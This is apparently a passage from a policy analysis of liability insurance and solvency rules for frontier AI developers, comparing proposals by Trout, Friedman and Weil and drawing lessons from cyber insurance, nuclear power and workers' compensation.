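Trout wants developers to form a mutual to provide this cover, since most insurers wouldn't sell it. If developers refused, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. Either insurer would probably have no competitors, so it could pay for safety research without the risk that a rival would use the results to take its customers.

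A single insurer could also slow safety improvements. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then want every developer to meet the current standard but not want to raise it. This is one reason Trout pairs his mandate with strict liability.

The ban on captive insurers is the largest difference from Shavell's rule, under which a firm with enough assets needn't buy insurance. Google could easily pay $2 billion, but Trout would still make it buy the policy because he wants someone outside the company to inspect its work. The mandate is therefore more a form of supervision than a test of whether developers can pay.

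Having more money available to pay claims would do little by itself to make AI development safer. In the numerical example, a $2 billion policy from a well-informed insurer raises the $10 billion developer's spending on care from $69 million to $87 million a year and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.83 percent. A developer that could already pay for the whole catastrophe wouldn't change its spending. Trout expects larger benefits because he thinks developers neglect safety for other reasons, such as overconfidence and competition for customers. Liability alone leaves some of those problems in place. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil, who supports wider AI liability, concedes that liability doesn't fix underinvestment in safety research, which benefits every developer.

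### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever a failed developer can't. Friedman models this on the state associations that use money from other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's claims.

For example, suppose OpenAI has $90 billion and owes victims $200 billion. The other developers would have to pay the remaining $110 billion. Under a formula based on compute, model size and AI revenue, Google might owe $44 billion (40 percent), Anthropic $27.5 billion (25 percent), Meta $22 billion (20 percent) and SpaceX $16.5 billion (15 percent). Judging by their finances in late 2026, they could probably raise this, though an accident that scared customers away from AI would make it harder. Victims would be much better off than under any insurance policy on sale.

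The scheme would leave OpenAI's own incentive to take care about the same, because the company would still lose only the $90 billion it had. Any improvement would have to come from rivals, who would have a reason to watch OpenAI. Friedman thinks they might share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or set up mutual insurers that offer more cover to members with better practices. He suggests an antitrust exemption to protect such agreements.

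The history of nuclear power gives some reason to doubt that sharing liability would lead AI developers to monitor each other's safety. Reactor owners had to help pay for each other's accidents from 1975, but they set up a body to inspect each other only after Three Mile Island. AI developers would also have to show their methods to direct competitors, and a rich developer could use safety demands to slow down a poorer one.

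Friedman would normally have rivals pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, which keeps moral hazard low. But he worries that this rule might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful company buy its assets. He therefore considers letting rivals pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. A developer that expected this would have less to fear from an accident, so the exception could undo some of the scheme's benefit.

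The contributions could also bankrupt a small developer. Without a cap like the one on reactor owners' payments, a startup with a 1 percent share of the $110 billion would owe $1.1 billion, more than twice the revenue threshold for SB 53's full duties.

### Insurers in place of auditors

Some lawmakers want private organizations to check AI developers' work. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor, and Connecticut has approved a pilot in which up to five such organizations could certify AI companies. In most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays the organization that checks it.

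Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares letting developers hire their own certifiers to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could pick the agency most likely to rate their securities favorably. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient. Weil thinks the problem would be worse if certification also protected a developer from lawsuits, as a failed California bill proposed.

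Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would check whether a developer was safe, or hire someone to do so, and would have to pay the claims if it approved a dangerous one. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay, but it wouldn't have to judge which models were safe. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would reassess a developer that began a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights.

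His best precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who needed to know which wiring and appliances could cause fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which works partly because their customers want safe appliances, but many victims of an AI catastrophe would never have been the developer's customers.

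Weil accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. For larger losses, he would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them liable if those assessments are false.

Developers could also shop for a lenient insurer. That insurer would eventually lose money on its mistakes, but if catastrophes are rare, it might collect premiums for decades first. Trout's single insurer avoids this problem, but if it is a mutual, the developers own the organization that assesses their risk. Each developer would still have a reason to be strict with the others, because it would share their losses.

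### What cyber insurance suggests

These insurance proposals depend on insurers being able to make developers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that they can, citing more than 20 years of cyber insurance. Trout replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). His employer sells AI insurance and could benefit from a mandate, though it didn't fund the research behind his argument.

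Insurers have struggled to price cyber risk because companies long had no duty to report most cyberattacks, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to price, because a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI.

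Trout points out that cyber insurance has been profitable overall. In 2017, the year of the global NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims and related costs. But he acknowledges that payouts were low partly because policies excluded catastrophes or limited coverage for them. The industry's profits are therefore weak evidence that insurers could price a policy that had to cover catastrophes.

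Cyber insurers have relied on long questionnaires that miss technical details, such as whether a company set up its encryption properly. They often base premiums on the customer's revenue or industry instead, so a company that improves its security gets little or no discount. This is Shavell's case of an insurer that can't observe how much care the customer takes.

Trout replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. They could also test AI models directly, which is far cheaper than testing how a reactor fails. And premiums based on size still make large-scale AI work more expensive. The table above supports this last point, since even an uninformed insurer can discourage projects that aren't worth the risk. But that insurer also makes the projects that go ahead slightly less safe, which supports Schwarcz and Wolff.

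Schwarcz and Wolff find that insurers keep their checks light so they don't lose customers to rivals. Trout largely agrees, which is why he wants one specialized insurer. He notes that most of the best examples of insurers improving safety are mutuals. His proposal therefore avoids much of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism, which applies more to Weil's proposal because its insurers would compete.

Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, the lawyers they provide sometimes discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, because victims could use the findings in court. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail and recommends disclosure rules and strict liability. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so hiding evidence of it is less useful.

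His main example is workers' compensation. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also changed over those years, so the insurers' work can't explain the whole decline.

Evidence from pollution insurance partly supports each side. Trout finds that insurance sometimes seems to increase pollution from small, frequent accidents but to reduce the risk of large ones, such as tank leaks. If AI is similar, a broad insurance mandate could make everyday accidents more common, while a narrow one might prevent some catastrophes.

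Schwarcz and Wolff prefer SB 53's reporting rules to greater liability. They argue that insurers would know much more about cyber risk today if governments had required reports 20 years ago. Trout also supports the reporting rules. Requiring reports first and insurance later would give insurers better data, but victims would have to rely on developers' own money in the meantime.

### What developers have asked for

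During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, Anthropic argued that the state should hold developers responsible for catastrophes that happened instead of penalizing them beforehand, but that approach works only if developers can pay for the harm.

By 2026, Anthropic wanted rules that applied before any harm. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending condition could cover a well-funded startup that has no sales and is therefore exempt from SB 53's full duties.

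Anthropic also proposed fines that rise with a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such fines would put more pressure on Google than a $1 million penalty does. But they wouldn't compensate victims, and a startup with little revenue might owe little no matter how much harm it had caused.

In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, suggests that the company's position on liability may matter most to insurers.

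The Future of Life Institute says AI developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto the businesses that use their models. Its bill would cancel any contract that made those businesses cover a developer's liability under the bill. But Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover someone else's losses. These could add to the claims on Anthropic's money after an accident.

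### Effects on competition

Trout's mandate would take a much larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. He thinks insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, so $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That would be less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 24 to 39 percent for a developer with $510 million in sales. The annual premium would also be about as much as a training run of 10^26 operations cost in November 2026, so the mandate could roughly double the cost of entering the market.

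Weil argues that a developer that can't afford its insurance premium should slow down or change direction. Shavell's analysis partly supports him, because a firm can borrow against its future profits to pay for insurance. Investors who put up $155 million to train a promising model might pay a similar amount to insure it.

Open-weight and academic developers can't so easily pay an insurance premium out of the gains from their work, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay them. They are more like the people in Shavell's original model, whose gains can't help them pay a premium. A solvency rule could therefore shut out a valuable open-weight project while admitting a less valuable commercial one.

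Insurance for open-weight models also has to last longer. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer would be liable for catastrophes up to five years after releasing a model's weights, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injuries. A developer with a one-year policy could release a model, stop buying insurance and have no cover for a catastrophe in the third year. Lawmakers could require developers to buy five years of cover in advance, but that would cost more, and insurers dislike such long commitments.

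An asset requirement would favor rich companies even more. At $20 billion, it would exclude all the smaller developers examined earlier. The oil producers that quit under the Texas bonding rule were mostly small and had worse environmental records than those that stayed, but nobody has shown that small AI developers are more careless than large ones. Having fewer developers could also worsen correlated losses.

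Allowing captives would help the largest companies most, because they could insure themselves while startups paid market prices or found no cover at all. That is another reason Trout would ban them. But his mutual would need rules to protect newcomers, since existing members would have a say in what their future competitors pay. He notes that American law already stops insurers from organizing boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. It might still set conditions that only a large company could meet.

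A developer couldn't escape these rules by moving abroad. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies if a victim lives in the state or if people there can use the model. But victims might struggle to collect from a foreign developer. Requiring proof of funds helps because the developer must show it before selling its service, much as a tanker needs a certificate before entering American waters. A state could fine American businesses that bought from an uninsured foreign developer, but it would have much less power over people who downloaded a free model. A strict rule could therefore leave Americans using more open-weight models from developers they can't sue.

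### Matching the requirement to the model

Some of these problems would be smaller if the required amount depended on what a model could do. Trout suggests a version of this that would tie smaller developers' required cover to how much AI work they do. Lawmakers could also use capability tests to set the amount, as the FAA uses simulations to set the cover for each rocket launch.

Suppose a developer needed insurance equal to a tenth of the worst damage its model could plausibly cause, and insurers charged 8 percent of the coverage limit.

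| Worst plausible damage | Required cover | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $8 million |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $160 million |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $1.6 billion |

A startup with a weak model would pay $8 million instead of $160 million, so it could enter the market and grow. Once its model was as dangerous as Google's, it would need the same cover as Google, however small its revenue. The cover in the last row is about the most that Trout thinks any company can buy, so a developer at that level would probably need a mutual insurer or public support.

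Academic researchers would usually benefit, because few of their models could cause $1 billion of damage. But a specialized biology model could need a lot of cover despite using little compute. If the requirement applied only to released models, a university could still study such a model in a secure laboratory. An open-weight model might need more cover than the same model offered only through the company's own service, because users can remove its safeguards.

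Scaling the solvency requirement with risk would also give developers of weaker models less reason to relocate, since they would save little by leaving, but developers of the most dangerous models would save the most.

A requirement based on test results would give developers a reason to make their models seem weak, or to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Regulators would therefore need testers that developers don't choose, and would have to repeat the tests as people found new ways to use a model. The damage estimates would still be rough. But regulators could raise the required amount for a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous and lower it for an expensive one that didn't, which a fixed compute or revenue threshold doesn't allow.
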